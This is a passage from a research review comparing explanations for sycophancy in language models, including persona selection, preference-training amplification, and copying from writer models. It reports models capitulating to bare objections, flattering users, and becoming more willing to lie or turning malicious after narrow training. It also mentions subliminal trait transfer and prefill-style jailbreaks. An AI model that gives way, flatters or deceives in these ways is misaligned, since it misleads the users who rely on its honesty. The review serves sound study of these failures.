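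But an underspecified character could have turned out in many ways, and the lack of detail doesn't explain why it became agreeable instead of, say, pedantic. The first version can offer a reason for capitulation. People probably ask "are you sure?" more often after a mistake than after a correct answer, so the question makes it more likely that the last speaker was wrong and will apologize. Once a reply begins with an apology, the rest has to be consistent with it. Marks and colleagues describe the same effect in attacks on safety training, where forcing a response to open with an offer of help makes the model likely to provide it.

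A later section covers experiments on whether base models agree with users. If base models don't agree often enough to explain the sycophancy of finished assistants, later training must have made the character more agreeable.

### Approved answers as evidence about the assistant

In the second version, training examples serve as evidence about the assistant's character. *The Persona Selection Model* states this idea formally. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Training on an answer y to a prompt x raises the weight of personas that would be likely to answer x with y, and lowers the weight of those that wouldn't. The result is still a distribution over personas, so the conversation can shift the persona further.

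This is Bayes' rule applied to characters. Suppose the model starts with a 70% weight on a candid expert and 30% on a people-pleaser, and each training answer is 1.2 times as likely to come from the people-pleaser. The answers can be harmless, such as a recipe with a cheerful opening or a compliment on a sensible question. After ten of them, the odds of the people-pleaser are

(0.3/0.7) × 1.2¹⁰ = 2.65

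which puts the people-pleaser at about 73%. Suppose also that the expert agrees with mistaken users 5% of the time and the people-pleaser does so 80% of the time:

| Training answers | Weight on the people-pleaser | Agreement with mistaken users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 28% |
| 5 | 52% | 44% |
| 10 | 73% | 59% |
| 20 | 94% | 76% |

Training on ten answers doubles the rate at which the model agrees with mistaken users, even though no single answer looks sycophantic and none needs to involve a mistaken user. The amplification theory can't explain this effect because it treats each prompt separately. Under persona selection, training the assistant to be cheerful about recipes can make it less honest about history.

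Training an assistant to tell small untruths should do more damage than training it to be cheerful. Marks and colleagues discuss an assistant that must keep its instructions confidential. If developers train it to answer untruthfully when a user asks about them, persona selection predicts that it will become more willing to lie in general. Training it to say that it can't disclose the instructions should avoid this. An assistant that learns to praise weak essays might similarly become less truthful about other things.

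Corrections work in the opposite direction and are stronger evidence. With the rates above, the expert corrects a mistaken user 95% of the time and the people-pleaser 20% of the time, so a correction is 4.75 times as likely from the expert. One correction after the ten pleasing answers would lower the probability of the people-pleaser from 73% to 36%, and a second would lower it to 11%. If persona selection is right, a modest number of frank corrections in the training data should offset many pleasing answers.

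The outcome also depends on which characters the model can choose from. A cheerful expert who tells the truth would explain the pleasant answers as well as a people-pleaser does. Suppose the initial weights are 30% for the people-pleaser, 10% for the cheerful expert and 60% for the plain-spoken expert. After ten answers the people-pleaser reaches 60%, and further answers can never take it past 75%. If the people-pleaser and the cheerful expert start at 30% each, the people-pleaser reaches only 45% after ten answers and can never pass 50%. Marks and colleagues therefore want to add stories about admirable AI characters to the training text. They cite Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of good AI behavior to pretraining made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of bad behavior made it behave worse.

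Preference optimization compares chosen answers with rejected ones, so if both are equally cheerful, their cheerfulness should not be evidence of which character the developer wants. The training data for OLMo 3 7B, the model in Fel and colleagues' experiment, contained very little visible sycophancy. The few sycophantic responses were more often rejected than chosen, which should have favored the candid expert. Persona selection can therefore explain how this data might produce a sycophant only if the rest of it favored a people-pleaser in ways too mild for an AI judge to flag.

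The arithmetic also can't be literally true of training on thousands of examples. At a constant ratio of 1.2, a hundred answers would make the people-pleaser about 35 million times as likely as the expert. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only an update on evidence. In one of their tests, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. When asked to continue the *user's* text, the model gave "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model typically showed no such preference, so training had changed more than the text the model writes as the assistant.

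### Evidence that training selects characters

The best evidence for persona selection comes from training that unexpectedly changes unrelated behavior. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic bird names. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. The training examples didn't reward that claim, but a writer who uses such names is more likely to come from that period.

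In a related experiment, training a model to write insecure code led it to say it wanted to harm people. This broader change disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, even though the code was the same. Persona selection explains this easily, since a programmer who inserts a flaw on request shows no malice.

The same method, called inoculation prompting, might work for sycophancy. If the training prompts asked for as much encouragement as possible, a cheerful answer would reveal little about the assistant's character. Suppose the request lowers the likelihood ratio from 1.2 to 1.02. Ten answers would then raise the probability of the people-pleaser only from 30% to 34%. The experiments with bird names and code show that characters can shift in this way, but they don't show that ordinary assistant training shifts them toward people-pleasing. Experiments on training models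 to be warm, discussed later, test that more directly.

### Persona vectors

Researchers have also looked for characters inside the network. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers known as activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that traits such as sycophancy correspond to directions in the space of activations, and named these directions persona vectors. To extract one, researchers prompt the model to show a trait and then to show its opposite. A judge model discards responses that are incoherent or out of character, and the researchers subtract one average from the other:

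v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

Adding a multiple of the vector v to the model's activations while it writes, which researchers call steering, should make it show more of the trait. Marks and colleagues report that Chen's vectors had this effect, and that training data, instructions and examples in the conversation could all strengthen or weaken the same vectors. This supports the idea that training and prompting both work by changing which character the model plays.

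*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) investigates when these directions form. It looks for vectors for four traits in 17 pretraining snapshots of OLMo-3-7B: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts describe a character named Alex and ask what Alex would do in some situation.

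Persona vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though the one for humor barely emerged even by the end. They may have existed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherently. Vectors from early snapshots also steered the finished assistant, which had been trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The vectors still changed during pretraining, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those at the end, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results.

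Preference training therefore didn't have to create the idea of a sycophant. But a model can represent a trait without being disposed to show it. A novelist who can write a convincing flatterer doesn't necessarily flatter anyone, and the extraction prompts elicited the same kind of performance from the model. The evil vector also formed early and steered the finished assistant, but that doesn't mean the assistant is evil by default. Something else has to explain why assistants are often sycophantic but rarely evil.

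Moskvoretskii and colleagues report a model's trait score with steering minus its score without it, so the steering results don't measure default behavior either. Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 for sycophancy by default and 80 with steering, a difference of 60. If further training raises the default score to 50 and the steered score stays at 80, the difference falls to 30 even though the model has become more sycophantic.

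This complicates one of their findings. The steering effect for sycophancy dropped at the DPO stage, which they interpret as suppression of the trait, but Fel and colleagues saw capitulation *rise* at the same stage. The two results are compatible because a model can become harder to steer toward a trait while showing more of it by default. The two studies also used different tests, and a model might agree less in its first answer but give way more easily when challenged.

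### Whether the view rules anything out

A theory that can cast the model as any character risks explaining every result. In the comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, a critic argued that the theory could also have explained the results if training on insecure code had *not* made models malicious, since most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but poorly taught. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate, and that the theory predicts only a rise in malice compared with the original model. The critic admitted that the opposite of the bird-name result would have been hard to explain, but still thought that surprising predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence.

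Marks and colleagues say that evidence against their theory would be behavior extremely different from that of any real person, fictional character or other persona. But they attribute many odd cases to imperfect acting. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Their best guess is that the model tried and failed to combine contradictory beliefs about the assistant. If imperfect acting can explain a result like that, almost no single answer could refute the theory.

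Proponents of persona selection also don't claim that the assistant is one coherent character in every context, so the theory is compatible with nostalgebraist's observation, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, that assistants' personas seem to become less coherent as models become more capable. For the same reason, inconsistent sycophancy, such as flattering users about their poems but being blunt about their code, would not disprove the theory.

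A stricter test would calculate the likelihood ratio before training. Researchers could give a base model a description of a candid expert, then one of a people-pleaser, and measure how probable the planned training answers are under each. They could use the ratio to predict whether training should increase sycophancy. If the answers were more probable under the expert description and the model still became more sycophantic, persona selection would be the wrong explanation for that model. If the training data consisted of comparisons between answers, the researchers would also need to measure the rejected answers.

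Sycophancy could also arise without a sycophantic character. Marks and colleagues consider how a model trained to maximize user engagement might learn a simple mechanism that switches among characters until one engages the user, even if no character has that goal. A user with a mistaken belief might then get a character who sincerely shares it, and a user with the opposite belief might get a different character. Another commenter on the essay doubted that pretraining text contained any precedent for some of GPT-4o's interactions with users, and suggested that the model had learned during later training to maximize engagement.

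nostalgebraist likewise blames training on thumbs-up data for producing "a horrible sycophant," but regards all such training as a way of writing a character, usually a careless one. The remedy would be to describe in detail a character worth having and train the model to be consistent with it. That should help if the assistant's own character is the problem. It would help much less if the model had learned to switch characters to suit each user, because the switching would continue however well developers had written any one of them.

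## The view that sycophancy is copied from training examples and other models

Assistants learn largely from examples that other assistants wrote. If those assistants are sycophantic, a new model can learn to be sycophantic from their examples, even if nobody who judged the examples favored agreement. On this view, developers should worry less about raters' preferences than about which models write their training data.

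A model trained to imitate answers that flatter users or give in to them will probably do the same. A more surprising claim is that a model can also learn sycophancy from answers that don't visibly show it. The main evidence comes from OLMo 3 7B, the open model that became more sycophantic although its training data contained hardly any sycophancy.

### Training pairs without a rater

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." After SFT, OLMo gave in to 12% of these challenges. DPO raised the figure to 32%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left it about the same.

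OLMo's DPO data contains about 260,000 pairs of answers. For nearly half of them, the developers used delta learning, in which a strong model writes every chosen answer and a weak model writes every rejected one, without anyone comparing the two. The strong model was Qwen3-32B, which gave way to 13.6% of challenges, and the weak one was Qwen3-0.6B, which gave way to 0.6%. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 selected the answers from a pool of 23 models. OLMo gave way 38% of the time when trained only on the delta-learning pairs, and 21% when trained only on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged.

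Blank and colleagues then had other pairs of models answer the same prompts, which gave them 15 new students. The best predictor they report of a student's capitulation rate is ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the capitulation rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. It explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When they reversed the original labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B wrote the chosen answers, the student capitulated only 0.6% of the time.

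The reversed student is less impressive than that figure suggests. Its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because its rambling answers exceeded the length limit. It also still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer.

A second open model, Tülu 3 8B, gives better evidence that it matters which models write the training answers. Its official DPO stage, which used answers selected by a GPT judge, lowered capitulation from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, capitulation rose to 27%.

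It is less clear that the writers' sycophancy is what passes to the student, because the larger model in a pair was often also the more sycophantic one. The log-ratio of the writers' parameter counts predicts the published student rates about as well, with an R² of roughly 0.8. The most informative pairs are those in which the smaller writer gave way more often:

| Chosen writer (its rate) | Rejected writer (its rate) | Student's rate, from 12% |
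|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B (46%) | OLMo-2-32B (27%) | 18% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27%) | OLMo-2-7B (46%) | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 25% |

With the OLMo writers, the student moved toward the more sycophantic model. With the Qwen writers, the student became more sycophantic when the larger model wrote the chosen answers, even though that model gave way slightly less often than the smaller one. The student also gave way 22% of the time when the chosen answers came from the larger of two Llama writers, whose own rates were nearly equal at 26% and 24%.

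Perhaps students learn a broader trait of larger models, such as responsiveness to the user's latest message. Six of the 11 challenges include an instruction such as "Correct yourself," and a model that got better at following instructions might follow those too.

### Why contrast passes on a difference

When one model writes all the chosen answers, the best way to predict the labels is to recognize who wrote what. Let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected writers give to an answer y. If one of two answers, a and b, comes from each writer, the probability that a is the chosen one is

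p_C(a) · p_R(b) / [p_C(a) · p_R(b) + p_C(b) · p_R(a)]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of

r(y) = log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]

Anything the two writers do equally often cancels out. Substituting this reward into the formula for the ideal trained model gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · [p_C(y)/p_R(y)]^(1/β) / Z

Suppose a user objects and the only possible replies are to hold firm or give way. The chosen writer gives way 20% of the time, the rejected writer 5%, and the student 12%. The chosen writer's odds of giving way are 4.75 times the rejected writer's, so DPO with β = 1 multiplies the student's odds by 4.75, and the student then gives way 39% of the time. A perfect imitator of the chosen writer would give way only 20% of the time. If both writers gave way 20% of the time, DPO would leave the student at 12%, but imitation would still raise it to 20%.

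Contrastive training can produce a student more sycophantic than either of the models that wrote its training examples. OLMo's sycophancy rate was 38%, nearly three times that of Qwen3-32B, the more sycophantic of the two.

Blank and colleagues also compared training methods on OLMo's full set of DPO pairs. Training the model only to imitate the chosen answers raised capitulation from 12% to 21%, a little under half of DPO's increase. Six other methods that use both chosen and rejected answers (KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO) raised it to between 32% and 45%, although one of the resulting models often failed to give a readable answer. Imitation evidently causes part of the increase, and contrasting chosen answers with rejected ones adds to it.

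However, the formula holds for each prompt separately, and OLMo's training data contains almost no prompts in which a user objects to an answer. Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations with more than one turn. A search found 11 in which the user raised a factual correction, and none of those showed a model abandoning a correct answer. The student must have picked up the writers' different reactions to objections from training on other prompts. Blank and colleagues approximate the reward with the log-ratio of capitulation rates, but the derivation doesn't explain why training on other prompts should affect how the student responds to objections.

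### Whether the chosen answers agreed more

A simpler explanation, based on Shapira and colleagues' amplification theory, is that the chosen answers agreed with users more often. To test this, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each answer endorsed the user's view, without telling it which had been chosen. About 6% of the answers in each group agreed with the user, and the rejected answers agreed very slightly more.

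They also looked at pairs in which exactly one answer endorsed the user's view. The endorsing answer was chosen 87% of the time when the view was true and 10.6% of the time (log-odds of −2.1) when it was false. By the amplification formula, such data should make a model *less* willing to endorse false claims.

This is good evidence that OLMo did not learn its tendency to give way from a visible preference for agreement. It is weaker evidence against the theory itself, because the theory concerns agreement with a view the user has expressed, and the challenges in the main test named no alternative answer. Blank and colleagues ran a separate set of challenges in which the user did name a wrong answer. OLMo accepted it 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterward, so there was no increase to explain, although a rate so close to 100% had almost no room to rise.

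### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues found that deleting training pairs had little effect on capitulation, which suggests that a few bad examples aren't responsible for it. They ranked the pairs by comparing each one with the change DPO made to the model's internal activations, then removed as many as 60,000 of the highest-ranked. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior.

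They also tried to concentrate the effect using logit-linear selection, which measures how much a prompt describing some trait raises a model's probability of giving the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and picks the pairs with the largest increase. They used a prompt about yielding to social pressure and trained a student on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs. This student yielded to pressure at most about three percentage points more often than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

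The quantity of data mattered more. Students trained on random samples of 10,000, 50,000 and 75,000 delta-learning pairs gave way 14%, 27% and 31% of the time. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so a developer would have to delete most of the data to remove the effect. Blank and colleagues instead suggest choosing writers with similar levels of sycophancy, or letting a judge select answers from a large pool of models.

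### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case of a trait passing through neutral data, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual setup. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers can become more likely to name cats as its favorite animal.

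In their mathematical account, Cloud and colleagues assume that the student and teacher start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs then moves it toward the teacher. This account can't directly explain OLMo's behavior, because OLMo's training examples came mainly from Qwen models, which don't share its starting weights.

Transfer between different models occurs but is much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on one another's numbers and counted the students that favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of students passed this test, and the median effect among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% passed, with a median effect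 of 2.5 points.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. It also usually faded when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer while updating all the weights of a small model. Blank and colleagues also updated all the weights, so LoRA can't explain their OLMo results.

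*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to preference optimization. A neutral student wrote all the number sequences, and a judge told to love a certain animal only chose between them. For cats, the difference between students trained on normal and swapped labels was about 11 times as large with DPO as with SFT. Swapping the labels reversed the effect, as it did for capitulation in OLMo. But the student and the judge were copies of the same model, and results for other animals were less consistent.

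Ordinary preference data can also make models sycophantic. Hu and colleagues used logit-linear selection to pick pairs from Tulu 2.5, an existing collection, and these pairs made student models sycophantic even when a different model was used to select them. Blank and colleagues reproduced the effect on the same collection. Selection failed on the delta-learning pairs, and they suggest this is because the signal is already spread throughout that data.

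OLMo's data still consists of ordinary answers to ordinary requests, not random numbers, and Blank and colleagues did not try to remove every trace of agreeableness from it. The students may have picked up something visible in the text but too mild for a judge to flag, such as an accommodating tone. Persona selection would also predict this. The trait that spreads can also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students trained on number sequences often become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's.

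### Scoring the training examples

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) searched for sycophancy in the training data of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and a smaller model, SmolLM3. They extracted a "sycophancy direction" for each model by a method much like the one used for persona vectors, using answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's opinion on 450 questions. They then measured how far each training example moved the model's activations along that direction, compared with the average example.

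SFT and preference data had similar average scores: 0.025 for both in SmolLM3, 0.052 and 0.066 in OLMo, and 0.014 and 0.001 in Tülu. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that models may be most exposed to sycophantic examples during SFT, which fits their finding that sycophancy is largely in place before preference training.

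They call these scores suggestive, not causal. A high score means an example activates the direction, but it doesn't show that training on the example makes a model sycophantic. To show that, they would have had to retrain the models without the high-scoring data.

There are other reasons for caution. OLMo's highest-scoring dataset consists of grade-school math problems about invented people, such as a farmer named Mr. Johnson. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named individuals and positive words such as "glad" and "fun," so the direction may partly track cheerful prose. Adding the direction to OLMo's activations at the layer used for scoring raised judged sycophancy by less than one point out of 100. For Tülu, the dataset ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking obtained with the base model's own direction.

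The number of examples is also a poor guide to their influence. OLMo gave way to 12% of challenges after about 4.3 million SFT examples, and to 32% after further training on 260,000 preference pairs. On an internal measure, chosen answers scored higher on average than rejected ones in all three models, although Sonnet 5 had found no such difference in the OLMo pairs. The measure may detect a difference that a reader misses, or only that the chosen answers are more cheerful.

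### Where the first sycophant came from

If models copy sycophancy from other models, the first of them must have acquired it some other way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Frontier models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data the researchers scored, and those models had gone through preference training whose details are undisclosed. Human approval could therefore be the original cause, one or two model generations back.

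As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored pairs of human-written Reddit replies that differed in how much Reddit users had liked them. The replies scored well below the models' own training data, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to differences between human and machine style. Comparing the replies within each pair is fairer because both are human-written. The more popular reply scored higher on average by 0.006 to 0.010, compared with 0.020 to 0.025 for chosen answers in the models' preference data. The human preference is therefore in the same direction but less than half as large, although Reddit voters are not doing the same job as paid raters or chatbot users.

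A small human preference could still be enough, because contrastive training can enlarge it with each generation. Suppose human approval doubles one model's odds of giving way, raising its rate from 2% to about 4%. A student is then trained to prefer that model's answers to those of an unaffected model. With β = 0.5, this squares the ratio between the two models' odds, so a student that started at 2% ends at about 8%. If that student writes the chosen answers for the next one, the next student's odds rise to 16 times the original and its rate to about 25%. Raters would have supplied only the first doubling. This assumes that the formula also holds for prompts outside the training data, which was only roughly true for OLMo.

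Copying therefore can't explain why any model became sycophantic in the first place, but it can explain why a developer with careful raters, or with none, might still end up with a sycophantic assistant. It can also explain why replacing the writers of the training examples could help when replacing the raters would not.

A direct test would use writer models that had never been trained on approval or on text from approval-trained models. If the larger of two such writers gave in to users more often, and its chosen answers made a student model sycophantic, then sycophancy would not need human approval even at the start. If the writers showed no difference and the student did not become sycophantic, the objection would look much stronger.

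## Which forms of sycophancy each view predicts, and how strong

All six explanations can account for an assistant that tells users what they want to hear, so finding such an assistant does not show which are correct. They differ on which forms of sycophancy should appear, how strong each should be, and what should make it stronger.

In this table, "strong" means the mechanism produces the form of sycophancy by itself under the conditions in the last column, and "weak" means it needs some further assumption.

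| View | Deference on facts | Deference on opinions | Capitulation | Praise and validation | Strongest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters reward their own beliefs | Strong for common misconceptions, absent where raters have no belief | Strong | Weak after a bare objection | Weak, unless people rate comments on their own work | Raters wrote the prompts and meant them |
| Raters cannot see the truth | Strong where checking is hard | Weak | Moderate, and higher if the user seems expert | Weak for a poem, moderate for one side of a quarrel | Raters lack time, tools or expertise, and users are usually right |
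| Optimization amplifies a small preference | Depends on the reward tilt | Depends on the reward tilt | Depends on the reward tilt | Depends on the reward tilt | Pressure is high and the starting model wavers |
| Training over-optimizes a flawed proxy | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Optimization goes far and the reward model had little data |
| The model plays an agreeable character | Moderate, since a knowledgeable character corrects some errors | Strong | Strong | Strong | Training answers sound like a people-pleaser's |
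| The model copies other models | Matches the writers | Matches the writers | Matches the writers | Matches the writers | Chosen answers come from a much more sycophantic model than rejected ones |

The amplification and copying rows list no particular form of sycophancy because those views explain only how an existing preference or habit grows or spreads.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues spell out what follows from the popular account that human feedback teaches models to agree. Raters should prefer validating responses across the board, and the best evidence would be a preference for validation where the user's claim is wrong. A general taste for supportive replies predicts this preference. Self-agreement, where raters favor replies that match their own beliefs, predicts that they would reward agreement with the errors they share and penalize agreement with other errors.

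### Conditions on which the views part

Changing who rates the responses should matter most if raters reward their own beliefs. In the earlier example, agreement with a misconception won 90% of comparisons when raters had written the prompts and 42% when they had not. By the amplification formula, at a pressure of 1, a model that initially agrees 30% of the time would end at 79% with labels from the prompt writers and at 24% with labels from the independent raters. If raters instead reward kind replies, the two sets of labels should look much the same. Sharma and colleagues expected more reliable feedback from crowdworkers other than the user who held the misconception.

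Who wrote the prompt should matter only if the writer means what it says. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF as playing a user, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena are real users. This difference might explain why the preference for agreement with invalid moral claims was much larger in Chatbot Arena.

The self-agreement and ignorance explanations both predict less sycophancy on factual questions when raters are experts or can easily check the answers. Their predictions differ more on matters of opinion. A political scientist knows more than most people about tax policy but still has opinions on it, so the self-agreement explanation predicts that experts who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement there too. The ignorance explanation gives less reason to expect deference on such questions, even when raters aren't experts.

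The hidden-truth view also predicts that sycophancy will differ sharply between topics, depending on whether raters can see the truth. Lang and colleagues note that when raters see everything that happened, their choices are enough to determine the best policy, so training no longer rewards deception. If training instead produces a people-pleasing character, the model should agree with mistaken users even on questions that anyone can look up.

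Only the hidden-truth view also predicts the opposite fault, in which an assistant gives more evidence than people want. In another example from Lang and colleagues, an agent prints a long installation log that the rater would rather not read, because a suspicious rater would take a missing log to mean that the agent skipped the work. Raters who distrusted agreement might similarly train an assistant to give users too many citations.

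The views predict different rates of sycophancy as optimization pressure rises. If the reward favors agreement by a constant amount, the amplification view predicts that the rate will eventually approach 100%. On the character view, the assistant cannot agree more often than the character it plays, which was 80% of the time for the people-pleaser in the earlier example. Training on another model's answers by imitation also limits the rate to that model's own, but contrastive training has no such limit.

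Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to measure how unsure a model is using its lead, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the wrong answer the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested one 5%, the lead is ln(18), or about 2.9, and a push of 2 doesn't change the answer. If the probabilities are 50% and 30%, the lead is about 0.5 and the same push changes the answer.

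If the model treats the user's claim as evidence, it should give up loosely held answers far more often than firm ones. Amplification predicts the same unless pressure is very high, because training adds a limited amount to the log-odds of agreeing. A model that plays a character who avoids conflict, or that has copied a habit of giving way, could give up both kinds of answer about equally often. Yao and colleagues call this pattern compliance, and several released models in their tests came close to it when the user's objection named an alternative answer.

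The views also differ on when in training sycophancy should appear. If raters' comparisons cause it, it should rise during preference optimization. The simulator version of the character view predicts some deference in the base model, especially on opinions. The copying view predicts an increase at any stage that uses other models' answers, including SFT. But finding sycophancy before preference optimization would not rule out the raters' influence because, as Sharma and colleagues argue, a preference model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it during reinforcement learning.

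A developer can also change only which models write the training examples, keeping the prompts and training method the same. The copying view predicts that the more often the writers are sycophantic, the more sycophantic the student will be. The character view predicts that the writers' manner also matters, so two writers that give in to users equally often could produce different students if one sounds more eager to please. If only raters' preferences mattered, new writers would affect the student's sycophancy only by changing how often agreeing responses win comparisons.

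### A poem, a bare objection and a checkable answer

When a user asks for comments on a poem, an independent rater judging those comments has never seen the poem before, so they can't share the user's false belief about it, and nothing about the poem is hidden from them. A rater who finds the poem dull should prefer comments that say so, and would reward praise only if they valued kindness for its own sake. If the poet does the rating, self-agreement could also explain a preference for praise, since poets often think well of their own poems.

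Kindness also explains only part of the sycophancy in feedback. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on the same texts while varying what the user said about them. A tendency to be kind predicts warmer comments when the user claims to have written the text, but not harsher ones when the user dislikes it. The comments shifted in both directions, as they would if the models were matching the user's opinion.

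The view that raters want to spare the user's feelings also predicts that they will favor validation more when the user seems closed to disagreement, even if the claim is the same. Self-agreement predicts no such difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for validating responses in conversations with less open users, though those conversations may have differed in other ways.

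A bare "are you sure?" gives the model no belief to match beyond doubt about its answer. It is evidence that the answer may be wrong, but seldom a good reason to choose another. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer to a question with four options, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right falls to

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28%

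The other three options have a combined probability of 72%. If they are equally likely, each has a 24% chance, so the original answer, at 28%, is still the best guess even though it is probably wrong. If the user names an alternative, much of that 72% may shift to that option, and switching can make sense.

Views that treat the user's word as evidence predict that a bare objection will produce doubt more often than a new answer. Raters who like politeness might reward an apology, but a model can apologize without changing its answer. Sharma and colleagues measured false admissions of error separately from changed answers. The character and copying views more easily explain a model that apologizes and then switches to a wrong answer nobody suggested. An apologetic character would probably do both, and a student model could learn both from another model.

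If a training stage rewards only answers that pass an automatic check, raters cannot have caused any sycophancy that the stage adds. Shapira and colleagues regard a bias toward agreement in such a reward as a specification failure, meaning that someone wrote the check badly. Testing for added sycophancy requires comparing the model before and after the stage, because sycophancy from earlier training can survive it.

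Training on math problems should discourage sycophancy when the problems include wrong suggestions from the user, because agreeing with them earns no reward. If the problems contain no suggestions, the reward gives no direct reason for sycophancy to change. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimizing models for reasoning made them better at resisting users' views, while alignment tuning made them more sycophantic.

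An increase during such a stage would be hard to blame on raters, but the reward could still cause it. Suppose the model gets a second attempt whenever it receives an automatic message that its first answer was wrong. If the message appears only after real errors, changing the answer is always the right response. A model trained this way might learn to change its answer after any objection, even though no rater ever preferred that.

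### How exact the predictions are, and what would count against them

Amplification makes the most exact predictions, giving a percentage for each prompt from the rewards, the starting rate and the pressure. The formula is a mathematical identity for a model that reaches the exact optimum, so experiments can only test whether real training follows it. If light optimization increased agreement on prompts where the reward tilt was negative, for example, it would show that training departs from the formula.

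The self-agreement view can predict how strong sycophancy will be only if researchers know how often raters share users' misconceptions. Otherwise it predicts only the direction of the effect. If raters whose beliefs were unrelated to the users' still produced an equally sycophantic reward model, that would be strong evidence against this view.

The hidden-truth view gives exact thresholds for how much raters must check answers or how suspicious they must be, but only in worked examples that specify the raters' beliefs. For a real chatbot, it predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. The clearest evidence against it would be a finding that showing raters the verified answer does not change their choices.

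The copying view makes numerical predictions only for capitulation on multiple-choice questions in students with 7 to 8 billion parameters, based on the line that Blank and colleagues fitted. For flattery or for larger models, it predicts only whether sycophancy will rise or fall. A student that became more sycophantic when its two writers were equally sycophantic would count against the view. The pair of Llama writers with nearly equal rates already comes close to such a case.

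The over-optimization view has formulas for how reward scores change, but for sycophancy it predicts only the direction of change, not the size. If new raters preferred the more sycophantic answers from later in training, that would be evidence against attributing sycophancy to the reward model's errors.

The character view also predicts only whether sycophancy will rise or fall, not by how much, and that prediction depends on someone's judgment of what character the training answers suggest. Because the view attributes all the answers to one character, it predicts that the forms of sycophancy will tend to rise and fall together. A single experiment in which praise increased and capitulation did not would be weak evidence against the view, since it allows for inconsistent characters, but a series of such results would leave it with few predictions.

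### Which views can hold together

Most of the views are compatible. The same rater can share some of a user's misconceptions, be unable to check other claims, and prefer the kinder reply throughout. Optimization can amplify the resulting preferences, and errors in the reward model can add to them. Other developers' models may then copy the result. Sharma and colleagues concluded only that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

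The character view can also be combined with a reward-based view. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model trained to maximize engagement, where the reward determines which character the model plays for each user, and the character determines what the model says.

The strict versions of these views conflict. Amplification theory treats each prompt separately, whereas the character view predicts that training on one subject will change answers on others. If fine-tuning only selected a character, there would be no separate mechanism for switching characters to please the user. Each part of the reward tilt either reflects what raters prefer or is an error in the reward model.

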